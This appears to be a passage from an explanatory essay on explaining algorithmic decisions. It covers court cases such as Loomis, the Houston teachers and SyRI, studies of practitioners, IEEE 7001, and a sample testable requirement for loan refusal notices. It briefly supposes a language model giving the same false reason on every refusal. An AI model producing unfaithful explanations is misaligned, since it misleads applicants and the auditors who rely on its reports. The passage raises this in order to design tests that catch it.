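The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access to information when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must instead show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. This protects the secret and also lets an official who has both the real calculation and the explanation compare them, which CK could not do by herself. The official may need help, as the Vienna court did.

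Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. The ruling came more than five years after her first court victory, and her case still had to go back to Vienna.

### Three cases where secrecy was the main obstacle

Earlier court cases mostly involved systems whose workings were kept secret. Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to them when sending him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept the weighting secret.

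The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the facts that went into the scores and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from treating a score as the deciding factor and required reports to carry warnings, including one that the company doesn't disclose how it calculates the scores. Secrecy was the obstacle to explaining the scores, since COMPAS is a fairly simple model whose accuracy a short list of rules can match. Checking the facts could have exposed a clerical error but not a flaw in the formula, and the warning gives judges no way to check the formula either.

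Houston's school district used a private company's statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its software secret, and the district didn't check the scores. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He thought the company could keep its software secret, but that the district should stop using the scores for dismissals if the process was unfair. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

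Secrecy was the main obstacle here too, but complexity contributed. Each teacher's score depended on the other teachers' results, so nobody could recalculate a score from one teacher's records alone. The district had also told teachers that correcting a single mistake would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

The Dutch case concerned SyRI, a government system that combined records from several agencies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government had refused to publish the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. It described a fairly simple system, the campaigners suspected a much more advanced one, and the judges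 had no way to tell who was right. Secrecy prevented the court from examining the system, so it also remained unclear whether the system was too complex to explain.

When a company keeps its method secret, courts can order it to disclose the method, to a judge alone if necessary, or stop an authority from relying on it. None of these courts had to decide what to do about a model that its own developers couldn't explain. An order to disclose such a model would produce something like the 100,000-page printout of weights. The Houston remedy would still work, because a judge can stop an organisation from using a model even if nobody understands it.

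### Who uses explanations inside organisations

The people in these cases were all outside the organisation that made the decision. Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for a study published in 2020, and found that most explanation methods in use were for the organisations' own engineers, who used them to debug models, rather than for the people the models affected.

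Engineers don't always use interpretability methods well. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists working with two popular tools and surveyed 197 others. Many of them trusted the tools' charts too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. If specialists misread these charts, a loan officer with less training is unlikely to do better.

Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues studied three departments of an American hospital where radiologists had AI tools. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgments and came without explanations. In only one department did the radiologists regularly take the results into account, and they worked to understand how the AI's findings related to their own. In the other two, the radiologists looked at the results but didn't let them change their final judgments, so the hospital was paying for advice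 that had little effect on patients.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that practitioners need a different kind of explanation. They spoke to six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. In their example, a system recommends a change of dose and shows a list with entries such as "kidney function +0.15", but the nurse wants to know why the change makes medical sense. They propose using language models to explain recommendations in those terms and, where appropriate, prioritising plausibility in context over exhaustive detail.

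This small study developed design ideas and illustrated them with mock-ups. The nurses probably need something better than a list of numbers. But if the system recommended a new dose because of a data error, a language model could still give an excellent medical reason for it. Meske and colleagues recognise that someone has to keep such explanations faithful. This has to be part of the design, because a nurse cannot check it during a shift.

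### Writing a requirement that a system can fail

"The system shall be transparent" is a poor requirement because no test could show that a system had failed it. Engineers need to know who the explanation is for and which question it should answer. They also need minimum standards for faithfulness and understanding, and a rule for what happens if the system doesn't meet them.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines earlier definitions and requirements for software that explains itself, using a smart coffee machine and a traffic control system as examples. It concludes that an explanation should be correct and measurably help its target group understand something, and that engineers should be able to adjust when it appears and how much it covers.

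They leave others to set the numbers, and their test for correctness would be hard for a lender to use because it requires an explanation to follow from "provably correct" models of the system. Engineers could meet this standard for a coffee machine, because they designed every state it can be in, but they have no provably correct model of what a large neural network has learned.

IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, is more testable. Alan Winfield and colleagues described a draft in 2021. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, level 1 is roughly a good manual. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4, what it would do in another situation. Engineers can choose a level for each audience before they build the system, and an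 assessor can check the finished product against it.

Ana's question about what would reverse her refusal is close to level 4. But the levels in that draft describe what a system must offer, without setting a minimum for how often its answers must be true. A lender would need to add that. Its requirement might look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Audience | Refused applicants, reading the notice at home without help |
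| Question | "Which facts led to my refusal, and what could I change to get the loan?" |
| Content | Up to four facts, each with the record it came from, and at least one change that the applicant could realistically make |
| Faithfulness of the change | Before sending each notice, the lender reruns the model with the change. The refusal must become an acceptance every time, and larger changes in the same direction must work too. |
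| Faithfulness of the facts | The lender tests 1,000 past refusals by replacing each fact with the value of a typical accepted applicant. In at least 950, no unlisted fact may raise the score more than a listed one. |
| Comprehension | Of 200 members of the public who read a notice about an invented applicant, at least 170 must pick the change that would get her the loan. They must also spot a planted mistake in her records more often than 200 others who read a bare refusal. |
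| Release | The lender releases the model only if it passes every test, and repeats the tests after retraining. If no version passes, the lender keeps the points table. |

The rule about larger changes is needed because a network's score can rise and then fall. If the notice lists a required income of $36,000, an applicant who comes back with $38,000 should not be worse off. The pass mark is 170 correct out of 200 people, or 85%, to allow for chance in who takes the test. The margin of error at that score is about five percentage points, so the true figure is probably at least 80%.

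The thresholds are matters of judgment, and a regulator might choose stricter ones. The test of the facts changes only one fact at a time, so it could miss the effect of a combination like the phone and card in the bank's fraud model. If the lender's model relies heavily on such combinations, the lender should also test pairs of facts.

Ana's points table would easily pass the faithfulness tests. A network might pass too, so this requirement doesn't ban opaque models. But a language model that wrote "recent missed payment" on every refusal would fail.

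The requirement still doesn't protect Ana if the lender retrains its model while she waits for the missed payment to drop out of the record. Her notice, though accurate when she received it, would be useless seven months later. The lender could promise to honour each notice for a year, provided nothing else about the applicant gets worse. It would then have to make some loans that its new model would reject, so it might reasonably set a shorter period.

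### What a requirement costs

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, so a small company could pay far more than 4%. The tests in the table are cheap by comparison, since paying 400 people $10 each would cost $4,000 and rerunning the model costs almost nothing. Rebuilding a model that fails the tests is expensive, which is a reason to run them early, while engineers can still choose a different design.

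The Dutch government's reason for keeping SyRI secret was that people could game it. That reason is weak for Ana's lender, because paying bills on time makes an applicant a better borrower. It is stronger for the fraud model, because a thief who knows that the bank flags payments when only the phone or only the card is abroad will try to make both appear to be in the same country. The bank could explain its rule to an auditor without publishing it. The risk of gaming also makes the fraud exception in Annex III seem sensible.

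Explanations can also give away trade secrets. A competitor could work out all of Ana's points table by sending in eight invented applicants, one for each combination of yes and no. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that a gradient explanation of a simple linear model reveals all its weights after a single query. A secret that one honest answer to a customer would expose was probably worth little anyway. Larger models take many more queries to work out, and a lender can limit how many one person makes. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also keeps sensitive material with a court or regulator.

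The most serious risk is that companies will comply only on paper. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18 and the required notices from 13. The law largely lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

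A lender could treat the requirement for Ana's notices in the same way, for example by rewording them until people passed the comprehension test and paying little attention to whether they were true. Someone other than the lender should therefore check faithfulness. A regulator could pick 100 notices at random each quarter and have an inspector watch the lender rerun the model. If 5% of all notices made a false promise, the chance of finding at least one in the sample would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The inspector wouldn't need to understand the network or take a copy of it.
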